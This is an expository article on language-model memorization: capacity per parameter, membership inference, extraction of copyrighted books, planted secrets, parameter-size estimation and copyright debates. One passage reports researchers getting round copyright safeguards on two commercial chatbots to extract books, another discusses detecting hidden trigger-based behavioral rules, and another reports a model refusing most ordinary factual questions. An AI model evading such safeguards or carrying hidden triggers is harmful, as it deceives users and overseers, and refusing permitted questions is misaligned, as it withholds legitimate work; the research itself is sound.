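Part of the pattern follows from how the score is defined, because a passage can't have more memorized bits than the reference model needs to encode it. If the reference model needs 200 bits for an English passage and 600 for a Japanese one, the Japanese passage's maximum score is three times as high. Ranking passages by the share of their bits that are memorized might give a different order.

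That can't be the whole explanation, because the model could recite the Japanese passage. A rare token probably also works as a cue. After a common English word, thousands of training passages continue in different ways, so the model divides its probability among them. A Japanese character that occurs in only one passage identifies that passage. Training on other text also does little to change the model's predictions after that character.

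*Memory Dial* (2026), which describes a method for making models memorize more or less, reports that frequent sequences are easier to memorize than rare ones. This is compatible with the FineWeb finding because the two concern different kinds of rarity. No passage in the FineWeb experiment had an exact duplicate, so passages differed in how unusual their tokens were but not in how often they appeared. A passage with rare tokens that appears many times should be the easiest to memorize.

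### Why reproducing a text doesn't prove memorization

Researchers usually test extraction by giving a model the beginning of a training text and checking whether it continues the text exactly. Morris and colleagues applied this test to their FineWeb models. When the dataset was very small, the models completed every training passage from its first 32 tokens. As the dataset grew, the extraction rate fell and then levelled off above zero, at almost exactly the rate for passages the models had never seen.

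On large deduplicated datasets, Morris and colleagues could not tell from successful extractions which passages had been in the training data. They attribute these extractions to generalization. Generalization can produce exact copies of ordinary prose because web pages contain many lists, notices and stock phrases that continue in a predictable way. Removing exact duplicates also leaves passages that differ in only a few words.

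Morris and colleagues point out that the right prompt can make a language model produce almost any string, so a model can output text it hasn't memorized. A prompt found by searching through many candidates may itself contain much of the information in the text. Extraction is therefore convincing evidence of memorization only if the prompt is short or ordinary and the same procedure fails on comparable text from outside the training data.

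A model may store half the information in a passage and still get one of the first few words wrong, so a failed extraction doesn't prove that it stored nothing.

### Membership inference from the loss

Membership inference can work even when the model has not stored a full copy of a text. Morris and colleagues used its simplest form, which computes the model's loss on a text and guesses that the text was in the training data if the loss is below a threshold. In the FineWeb experiments, this always scored higher than extraction, in some cases reaching 0.97 out of 1 while the extraction rate was zero.

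The score is F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of texts labeled as training data that really were, and recall is the share of training texts that the test labels correctly.

On an even mixture of training texts and unseen texts, randomly labeling half of them as training data gives an F1 of 0.5. Labeling all of them as training data gives 0.67, because recall is perfect and precision is 0.5. So an F1 of 0.65 is weak evidence of success unless we know how the tester chose the threshold.

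### A law for membership inference

Morris and colleagues found that the score falls along an S-shaped curve as the dataset grows relative to the model's capacity. They fitted a formula to the results from their small text models. With one correction, it is

F1 = ½ × [1 + 1.34 × σ(−0.034 × (D/C − 33.14))],

where D is the size of the dataset, C is the model's capacity and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). The function σ runs from 0 to 1.

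The correction replaces the ratio C/D, printed in the June 2025 text, with D/C. For an infinite dataset, C/D is zero, and the printed constants give an F1 of about 1.0. This contradicts the paper's statement that the score falls to 0.5, the level of random guessing. With D/C, the formula gives about 1.0 for a tiny dataset and 0.5 for an infinite one.

The dataset sizes that Morris and colleagues chose for testing the formula also fit the corrected version. They wanted scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55, which the corrected formula gives when D/C is 12, 48 and 107. These values are in the proportion 1 : 4.0 : 8.9, close to the 1 : 4.1 : 9.1 of the actual dataset sizes. So the printed formula probably contains a typesetting error, and the calculations used the right ratio. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version, *How much can language models memorize?*, still mentions scaling laws for membership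 inference but doesn't give the formula.

The ratio is easier to use in tokens per parameter. If each entry in the dataset is a 64-token sequence, as in the earlier experiments, the chosen dataset sizes imply that D/C is about 15 times r, the number of training tokens per parameter. The formula then becomes

F1 ≈ ½ × [1 + 1.34 × σ(1.13 − 0.52r)].

The formula gives 0.51 at 10 tokens per parameter. At 20, its result differs from 0.5 by less than one part in a thousand. Morris and colleagues note that current language models train on at least 100 tokens per parameter, where the formula predicts that a loss threshold can't distinguish an average training text from an unseen one.

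### Testing the law on larger models

Morris and colleagues checked the law by training two larger GPT-2 models, with about 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets for which it predicted scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55. The datasets for the 1.5-billion-parameter model had about 19 million, 77 million and 171 million entries. The table's second column shows each model's capacity, at 3.6 bits per parameter, divided by the number of entries. This ratio is the same for both models because the datasets grow in proportion to the parameters.

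| Tokens per parameter | Capacity per entry | Predicted F1 | Observed, 125M model | Observed, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 297 bits | 0.95 | 0.980 | 0.959 |
| 3.2 | 73 bits | 0.75 | 0.657 | 0.711 |
| 7.0 | 33 bits | 0.55 | 0.534 | 0.546 |

Morris and colleagues say their predictions are generally within 1.5 points of the observed scores. That is somewhat generous, since three of the six are off by 3 points or more. The largest error is 9 points, for the smaller model at 3.2 tokens per parameter. That model scored 0.657, slightly below the score from labeling every example as training data when half of them are.

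The formula's errors look less serious when we convert them into amounts of data. The formula gives 0.657 at about 4.4 tokens per parameter and 0.711 at about 3.7, so for the middle row it puts the decline too late by roughly 40% for the smaller model and 16% for the larger one. That is accurate enough for a rule of thumb about where a loss threshold stops working, especially since the researchers had fitted the formula to much smaller models.

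In the bottom row, the test barely beats chance. This is more puzzling, because a full model has 33 bits of capacity for each training passage, enough to shorten every passage's codelength considerably. The model may no longer use most of its capacity for individual passages, or a single threshold may be a poor way to detect what it has stored.

### Stronger membership tests

Some texts are much easier to predict than others, whether or not a model has trained on them, so a low loss may only mean that the text is simple. Suppose the codelengths of unseen passages average 200 bits with a standard deviation of 50, and training on a passage saves 10 bits. A random training passage then has a shorter codelength than a random unseen one only 56% of the time. If the tester could estimate how difficult each passage is and reduce the remaining variation to a standard deviation of 10 bits, this would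 rise to 76%. (Both figures assume normal distributions.)

This percentage is called the AUC, and random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Stronger tests raise it by training reference models, some with the text and some without it, and checking which group the target model resembles. Training so many models takes a lot of compute, so researchers had mostly run these tests on small models or used weaker tests instead.

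In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) scaled up LiRA, one of the strongest membership inference tests. They applied it to models with the GPT-2 architecture and 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and trained the reference models on over 20 billion tokens from C4, a collection of web text. The test succeeded on pretrained language models, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

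The law therefore describes one simple test, a loss threshold, and doesn't limit membership inference in general. A billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens would have 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio at which the law predicts that a loss threshold does no better than chance. An AUC below 0.7 is still modest for a method that needs many additional training runs, so both studies suggest that membership is hard to infer for typical text.

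Neither result shows how safe a particular text is. A test would also have an AUC of 0.7 if it identified 40% of the training texts with certainty, leaving their owners with no protection, and guessed on the rest.

### Books that models know almost by heart

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* showed that models reproduce more training text when the model is larger, when the text is repeated more often in the training data, and when the prompt is longer. All three relationships are log-linear, so each doubling of model size, for example, adds roughly the same amount of reproduced text.

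Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models with public weights for memorized text from 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. The researchers drew half of the sample at random and chose the rest by hand, including popular titles, obscure ones, and books by authors who were suing Meta.

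They divided each book into overlapping windows of 100 tokens, starting a new one every 10 characters. For each window, they calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly the last 50 tokens when given the first 50. They counted a window as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, which corresponds to a codelength of at most about 10 bits for the 50 tokens, or 0.2 bits per token.

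Cooper and colleagues checked whether unseen text could pass this test by chance by running it on Llama models with books published after the models' training data ended. In their most detailed example, only windows containing the copyright notice or popular quotations reached a probability of 10^−15. Every other continuation therefore had a codelength above about 50 bits, far over the 10-bit limit. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books, gave similar results. The few windows it could complete contained famous text, such as Bible verses, that had probably appeared elsewhere in its training data.

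With this control, extraction is good evidence of memorization. The test is also conservative, since many passages that a model has partly memorized may fall between 10 and 50 bits.

Most models had memorized little of most books. Only about 0.6% of random Books3 windows passed the test for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, but that model had memorized practically all of George Orwell's *1984* and 96% of the first *Harry Potter* book. The next table shows how much of two books could be extracted at three higher probability thresholds. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

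| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

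Both books were in the training data of all three models, so being in the data isn't enough for memorization. The most likely reason for the difference is repetition. People quote and copy popular books all over the web, so models see their text more often during training. Cooper and colleagues found support for this in passages that several companies' models had all memorized, such as two from Toni Morrison's *Beloved* that contain widely copied quotations. But they didn't count how often each book appeared in the training data, so they couldn't measure the effect of repetition directly.

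Models of similar size can memorize very different amounts of the same book, which the book's popularity can't explain. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% for DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model and 6% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. Newer Llama models had generally memorized more than older ones of about the same size. These differences could come from which sources developers used, how thoroughly they removed duplicates and how often they repeated a source, but developers keep most of those details secret.

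Prompt length also affects how much memorized text can be recovered. About 12.5% of *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The weights were the same in both tests, so the lower figure mainly reflects the difficulty of retrieving stored text with a short prompt. For some other books, the extractable share leveled off well below 100% even with long prompts.

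These tests recover a book only in pieces, and the tester has to supply the real text before each piece. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to generate *Harry Potter* continuously from Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the model the first few words, then only its own output and the chapter headings. The result was almost identical to the 304-page original, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They describe this as an extreme case, unlike most of the books they tested.

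Llama 3.1 70B memorized whole books, even though it had far more training tokens per parameter than the ratio at which membership inference should succeed under the law. This result is consistent with the law, which describes average passages from a dataset without exact duplicates. Famous books are atypical, and their text is duplicated in training data.

### Books in commercial chatbots

Companies usually keep the weights of their commercial models private and add safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models in August and September 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They first checked whether each model would continue a short opening passage from a book, which required getting around the safeguards on two of the models. If a model continued the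 passage, they repeatedly asked for more. They then measured what share of the book appeared in the output in long, nearly verbatim stretches.

The best runs recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most runs on the eleven copyrighted books tested recovered 10% or less. The researchers recovered at least 94% of two copyrighted books and two older ones from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

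Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and make no general comparison, so these percentages don't rank the models by how much they have memorized. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% is weak evidence of what its weights contain. A low figure can mean that the model memorized little of the book, that its safeguards worked, or that the prompts were poor.

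The high figures are more informative, because a model couldn't plausibly compose 95.8% of a novel in nearly the same words from general knowledge of English. But Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized, so we can't estimate from their results what share of all books is recoverable.

### Secrets under two kinds of fine-tuning

Whether a model memorizes a passage can also depend on the training method. Tan and colleagues tested this by planting secrets in fine-tuning data. They used the same model and adapter design as in their addition experiment, and again compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains directly on the correct answers, with GRPO.

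The main task was to read a field, such as an employee's ID, from an invented personnel record. The record was in the prompt, so the model didn't have to remember it. Tan and colleagues mixed in other questions whose answers appeared only in the training targets, so a model could answer them only from what the adapter had stored. These answers were 18 random two-digit codes (6.6 bits each) and 36 random eight-digit numbers (26.4 bits each).

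Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO both reached 100% accuracy on unseen personnel records. But supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit secrets and 60% of the bits in the eight-digit secrets, while GRPO stored none of the bits in either set.

For supervised fine-tuning, the number of repetitions made a large difference. The table covers the eight-digit secrets. Training passed through the data three times, so a secret with one copy had three exposures. The last column gives the typical chance that the model would produce the whole number in one attempt, calculated from the remaining codelength.

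| Copies in the data | Exposures | Bits stored, out of 26.4 | Chance of producing the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 1 in 4 million |
| 4 | 12 | 18.9 | 1 in 180 |
| 16 | 48 | 23.8 | 1 in 6 |

After three exposures, the adapter holds a sixth of the secret's information, but someone who can only query the model still has practically no chance of extracting it. After 48 exposures, a handful of attempts would probably reveal it. The adapter's capacity was not the limit, because all the secrets together contain about 1,100 bits and the adapter could hold over 4 million.

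GRPO stored nothing because its only information about the correct answer comes from rewards for answers the model generates. For each question, the model generates eight answers. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it begins with the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. If all eight are wrong, they all earn 0, and the rewards don't indicate what the correct answer is. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct digits at every exposure, even if the model would not have generated them.

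An eight-digit number is almost impossible to guess, and the model never produced a correct one during GRPO training. It sometimes guessed two-digit codes correctly. For each two-digit code with 64 copies, the model generated 1,536 answers, of which between 0 and 10 were correct. These few rewards reduced the average codelength of these codes only slightly, from 9.1 bits to 8.9. The codelength of the code that the model had guessed correctly ten times fell by 0.48 bits.

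These small gains count as zero because the measure gives credit only below 6.6 bits, the codelength of a uniform guess among the possible codes. The model started above that level because it gave some probability to answers that weren't two-digit codes. So "none" slightly understates what GRPO changed, but supervised fine-tuning changed far more, bringing the same codes to 0.03 bits or less.

Tan and colleagues tested only one base model and one adapter design, and their learning rate for GRPO was a tenth of the rate for supervised fine-tuning. A higher rate might have strengthened the effect of the few correct guesses, but it couldn't have helped with eight-digit numbers that the model never produced. A reward that gave partial credit for each correct digit might have helped, because the model could then learn a long number one digit at a time.

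GRPO also might not prevent a secret from being recovered if the model had already learned it in earlier training. The model would then often produce the right answer, and each reward would make that answer more likely. In the addition experiment, the model stored some information about its GRPO training examples in this way.

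## How much unintended content a full-size model could hold

A model with 8 billion parameters could store 28.8 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes) at 3.6 bits per parameter, or 16 billion bits (2 gigabytes) at 2 bits per parameter. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens, the higher estimate is about 0.002 bits per training token.

If a model that has already learned English needs 1 bit to store each character of a book, a novel of 600,000 characters takes 600,000 bits. At that rate, 28.8 billion bits would hold about 48,000 novels if the model stored nothing else. The 1-bit figure is a round number assumed for the calculation, and the true number depends on the book and on how well the model predicts it. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

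| Bits per parameter | Basis | Total | Bits per training token | Novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Facts with 100 exposures | 8 billion bits (1 GB) | 0.0005 | 13,000 |
| 2 | Facts with 1,000 exposures | 16 billion bits (2 GB) | 0.0011 | 27,000 |
| 3.6 | Random tokens | 28.8 billion bits (3.6 GB) | 0.0019 | 48,000 |
| 16 | Limit of 16-bit weights | 128 billion bits (16 GB) | 0.0085 | 213,000 |

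The training text is far larger than any of these totals. At about 4 characters per token, 15 trillion tokens contain 60 trillion characters, or 60 trillion bits at the same rate of one bit per character. The model could hold 0.05% of this at 3.6 bits per parameter, and only 0.2% if all 16 bits of every weight stored text. Even without the capacity measurements, we can therefore conclude that such a model can't hold most of its training text word for word. If nine-tenths of the text were duplicates, the model could still hold only 2% of the rest at 16 bits per weight.

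Nobody reads all 15 trillion tokens before training, so a model with room for 48,000 novels could hold a great deal of text that its developers didn't choose to include and don't know about.

The share of the training text a model could hold depends on the number of training tokens per parameter. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters trained on the same 15 trillion tokens could hold about 6% of the text.

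### What the extrapolation assumes

The calculation applies constants measured on small models to a much larger one. An 8-billion-parameter model is 400 times the size of the largest model in the random-sequence capacity experiments and 16 times the size of the largest biography model. In both experiments, capacity grew in proportion to model size, but nobody seems to have repeated either one at 8 billion parameters, though a large laboratory could afford to. Filling 28.8 billion bits takes about 41 million random sequences of 64 tokens. The small model of Tan and colleagues needed roughly 400 exposures to each sequence to reach 3 bits per parameter. At that rate, training would take about a trillion tokens, or 7% of the 15 trillion.

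The constants also come from data that the models saw hundreds or thousands of times, while rare facts in web text have to share a model's capacity with everything else it learns. But even at 0.05 bits per parameter, the lowest rate in the biography experiments with irrelevant text, an 8-billion-parameter model would hold 400 million bits, or about 670 novels.

A full-size model must also use some of its capacity for general skills. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* divides a model's parameters into those for facts, those for procedures such as reasoning, and those for language itself. This division is useful, but nobody has measured the shares, and the same weights may serve several purposes. The figure of 1 bit per character already assumes that the model has learned English. If English and the model's other skills took up half of its capacity, 24,000 novels would fit in the other half.

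These corrections mostly lower the estimate of how much ordinary training would store. The capacity itself could be higher than 28.8 billion bits, because the measured constants are lower bounds.

### Why the total can't exclude a small item

A capacity of 28.8 billion bits could be filled by 48,000 novels, a billion eight-digit numbers, or some mixture of text, facts and skills. We can't tell from the capacity alone what a model has stored, so to learn whether it has stored a particular text, we have to test it on that text.

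At 1 bit per character, an item of 1,000 bits could be a paragraph of roughly 170 words, enough to spell out a rule in some detail. It could also be three random 256-bit encryption keys. The item would use the capacity of about 280 parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter, or 500 at 2 bits, which is about one 29-millionth or one 16-millionth of the model's total. If the true capacity were a thousand times smaller than the 3.6-bit figure implies, the item would still take up only one part in 29,000. A model that is already full can store the item by giving up 1,000 bits of something else.

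No realistic capacity limit can therefore rule out a 1,000-bit item, and measuring the total could not detect one. The small models of Morris and colleagues differed from one another by about 0.3 bits per parameter. In a model with 8 billion parameters, that difference would be 2.4 billion bits, or 2.4 million such items.

This arithmetic, based on the measured constants, shows only that the item would fit. Almost anything of that size would fit, so room for a particular secret is hardly evidence that the model contains it. The secret must also have been in the training data, or training must have rewarded the model for producing it, and the model must have seen it often enough to learn it. When Tan and colleagues planted secrets in fine-tuning data, learning was limited by too few exposures, not by capacity.

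How often a fact appears also matters more than how famous its subject is. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, language models correctly answered 73% of questions about the names of prominent places and institutions, but only 47% of questions about when they were founded. Thousands of pages mention a well-known bridge without giving the year it opened. Two standard measures of academic impact explained only about 35% of the variation in how many models recognized a given computer scientist, so an outsider can't predict very well from fame alone what a model has stored.

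Ordinary prompts may also fail to reveal text that a model has memorized. Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models only on the novels of Haruki Murakami. The models then reproduced long passages by more than 30 other authors, in some cases over 80% of a book. The fine-tuning data didn't contain those books, so the information must have been in the weights already.

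### Stored facts and learned behavior

The capacity experiments measure how well a model predicts text or facts that the experimenter already has. They don't measure behavior, such as a tendency to recommend one company whenever a user mentions a certain town. That rule fits in a sentence of 100 characters, or about 100 bits to a reader who knows English. Nobody knows how many bits of a model's weights it would take to follow the rule in every conversation that mentions the town, however the user phrases it. It could take more bits than the sentence, because the model must recognize many different situations, or fewer, if the model already has most of the necessary skills and training only has to connect them.

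A rule can also determine far more bits of output than it takes to store. The division rule that small models learned in Song and Ye's experiments is an example. A rule's size in bits is therefore a poor guide to how much it affects what a model does.

Codelengths can help test whether a model has learned a suspected rule. A tester could write some conversations in which the model follows the rule and others in which it doesn't, then compare how well the model predicts each set. This works only if the tester has guessed what triggers the rule. If a rule shortens the codelength of one passage in a million by 100 bits, the average over all passages changes by 0.0001 bits, which is too small to notice.

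### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

Companies often keep their models' parameter counts secret. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which Bojie Li first published in April 2026, proposes estimating a model's size from the facts it has stored. Li's idea is that a larger model can store more obscure facts.

The test has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of difficulty. Many ask for a fact from Wikidata, such as the year a museum was founded. Others ask for a computer scientist's field and one piece of evidence, such as a paper or a co-author. Six models of increasing strength define the tiers. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second doesn't. The hardest tier contains questions that none of the six could answer.

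In the revised version of the paper, a model's score is its average share of correct answers across the tiers. Li fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to the score. He estimates a closed model's size by finding where the line reaches that model's score.

To check the method, Li left out each of the 93 models in turn and estimated its size from the others. The typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two. Some were much further off. Nvidia's Nemotron-70B came out at 490 billion parameters, and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at 18 billion. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of about 3.2 in each direction.

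The estimates don't use the measured bits per parameter, and couldn't easily do so, because the questions cover very little information. Even at 50 bits each, 1,400 answers come to 70,000 bits, which 35,000 parameters could hold at 2 bits per parameter. The method works only if the questions are a fair sample of everything a model knows and if developers expose their models to rare facts in similar ways. Because Li has published the questions, a small model could also be trained on the answers, and the method would then greatly overestimate its size.

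Refusals cause errors in the other direction, because a model that declines to answer gets no points even if it knows the fact. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. The newer model's overall score was 21.5 points lower, which on Li's line corresponds to a model 22 times smaller. The estimate for Claude Opus fell from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals and treats such estimates as lower bounds.

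### The replication and Li's reply

The first version of the paper attracted attention for its estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. In *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reproduced the results from the published code and found two serious problems.

One error was in the scoring. The original test subtracted points for wrong answers, so a small model that guessed a lot could score below zero on the hard tiers. According to the paper, these negative scores counted in full, but the code raised them to zero. This raised the small models' scores and flattened the line relating score to model size, so a given improvement in score corresponded to a larger increase in size. Ten additional points corresponded to a model almost five times as large on Li's line, but only 2.3 times as large after the corrections.

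Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, often because several researchers or places had the same name. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to 1.5 trillion parameters. They warn against trusting that number either, because their main finding was that the result depends heavily on the method.

| Estimate for GPT-5.5 | Parameters | 90% prediction interval |
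|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 9.7 trillion | 3.2 to 29 trillion |
| Sturb and LawrenceC | 1.5 trillion | 0.3 to 8.3 trillion |
| Revised paper | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15 trillion |

Li replied that he had produced the paper, code and questions with AI agents in about four days, without outside review. When he tried several combinations of scoring rules and reference models, the estimate for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He concluded that the method "cannot reliably estimate" the sizes of closed models for now. The revised paper gives its results as wide ranges and no longer penalizes wrong answers, which makes the disputed scoring step irrelevant.

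Li originally chose the scoring rule that best fitted the models of known size. Sturb and LawrenceC found another penalty that fitted those models even better but gave what they considered very low estimates for the closed ones. So a good fit to known models isn't enough to choose a rule for the largest closed models, especially since only a few models of known size have a trillion parameters or more. It would help if companies disclosed the sizes of some of their older models.

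The comparisons among open models are more reliable. At a given size, models released between September 2023 and June 2026 showed no clear improvement in their knowledge of obscure facts, although newer ones were much better at reasoning. Sturb and LawrenceC reached the same conclusion under every variation they tried on the original data. This fits the idea that newer training methods don't store many more facts in each parameter. However, the evidence doesn't rule out slower progress. The upper end of Li's 95% interval is a yearly gain equivalent to making a model 1.8 times as large.

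In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters also predicted knowledge better than the number active for each token, as the biography experiments would suggest. But Sturb and LawrenceC point out that in the original data, using active parameters made the typical error in estimated size only about 13% larger.

### The argument that limited capacity protects authors

The 3.6-bit figure quickly entered the public debate about copyright. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *How courts should treat AI models memorization of some content* (2025) cited it when discussing the lawsuits against AI companies. VentureBeat's *How much information do LLMs really memorize?* suggested that the findings may ease concerns about models memorizing copyrighted or sensitive material. It argued that because a model's capacity is fixed, more training data leaves less capacity for each text and makes any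 particular text less likely to reappear.

This argument holds for the average text but not for an individual author, because models don't divide their capacity evenly. In our 8-billion-parameter example, a 64-token passage gets about 0.12 bits on average, but the model could still store 48,000 complete novels. Llama 3.1 70B, which can reproduce nearly all of one *Harry Potter* book, would need only about one 400,000th of its capacity to store a novel. More training data can even increase the memorization of a text if the new data contain additional copies of it. VentureBeat does mention that unusual texts may be more vulnerable than the average text.

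At 1 bit per character, 3.6 bits can store between three and four characters of ordinary English prose. The article says that 3.6 bits can't store even one letter of English, which needs 4.7 bits, but the 4.7-bit figure applies to letters drawn at random.

*Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) argues that the privacy risk of word-for-word memorization is overstated, particularly for text that appears fewer than four times in training. It adds that a model memorizes less as its command of language improves, because it can rely on general patterns. The point about repetition agrees with Tan and colleagues' results for planted secrets. But a full-size model has ample room for personal data. The invented biographies of 10 million people contain 516 million bits, about 3% of what an 8-billion-parameter model could hold at 2 bits per parameter. A model also can't replace memorizing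 a phone number with general patterns, because nothing else in the text predicts its digits.

### The argument that a model is a compressed copy

Some opponents of the AI companies describe training as compression. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by book authors, the plaintiffs' expert compared it to turning a large file into a ZIP file that loses some of the content. If that were right, a model would contain a degraded copy of everything it trained on.

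The capacity figures are strong evidence against this as a description of the whole training set. An MP3 file typically keeps about a tenth of the data in every song. If our example model compressed all its training text at one uniform rate, each novel would get about 290 bits, which is enough for roughly 50 words but too little to recover a recognizable book. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag objects on similar grounds in *The Fallacy of Compression*, writing that audio compression discards the same kinds of information from every file, whereas language models memorize unevenly and unpredictably. Finding one memorized work therefore doesn't prove that a model has memorized the others to a similar degree.

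A claim about particular works is harder to dismiss. In its complaint against Microsoft and OpenAI, the New York Times presents articles that GPT-4 could recite and calls them a small fraction of the Times works "substantially encoded within the parameters" of OpenAI's models. A million articles of 6,000 characters each would take 6 billion bits, about a fifth of the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model and only 0.2% of the capacity of a trillion-parameter model. A large model could therefore hold that many articles, but this doesn't show that OpenAI's models do. The newspaper would have to test a random sample of its articles, since the ones it could extract may not be typical.

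Counting bits also can't settle the legal question, because copyright protects an author's expression but not facts or ideas. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues point out in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) that theoretical results on memorization can show that a model contains some information about its data without showing what information. The same is true of measured capacity, since a thousand bits could encode a paragraph from a novel or the birth dates of 60 people.

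Haviv and colleagues also argue that information in a model isn't automatically a copy. An encrypted file whose key nobody has contains as much information as the original, they write, but arguably isn't a copy of it. Someone who extracts a book by supplying passages from it also contributes part of the information. Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann disagree. They hold that a model has memorized a work if someone can reconstruct a nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model, and that this may be enough to make the model a copy under American and European law. Haviv and colleagues report that a German court accepted in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that a model can itself be a copy.

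With the codelength method, a tester can account for what the prompt contributes by counting only the tokens the prompt didn't supply and comparing the result with that of a reference model that never saw the book. However, the tester has to repeat this for each model and each work. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher whose team extracted 600 memorized passages from GPT-2, cautions that findings about that model may not hold for larger and newer ones. Even GPT-2 may have memorized more than those 600 passages, because the team checked only 1,800 candidates by hand.
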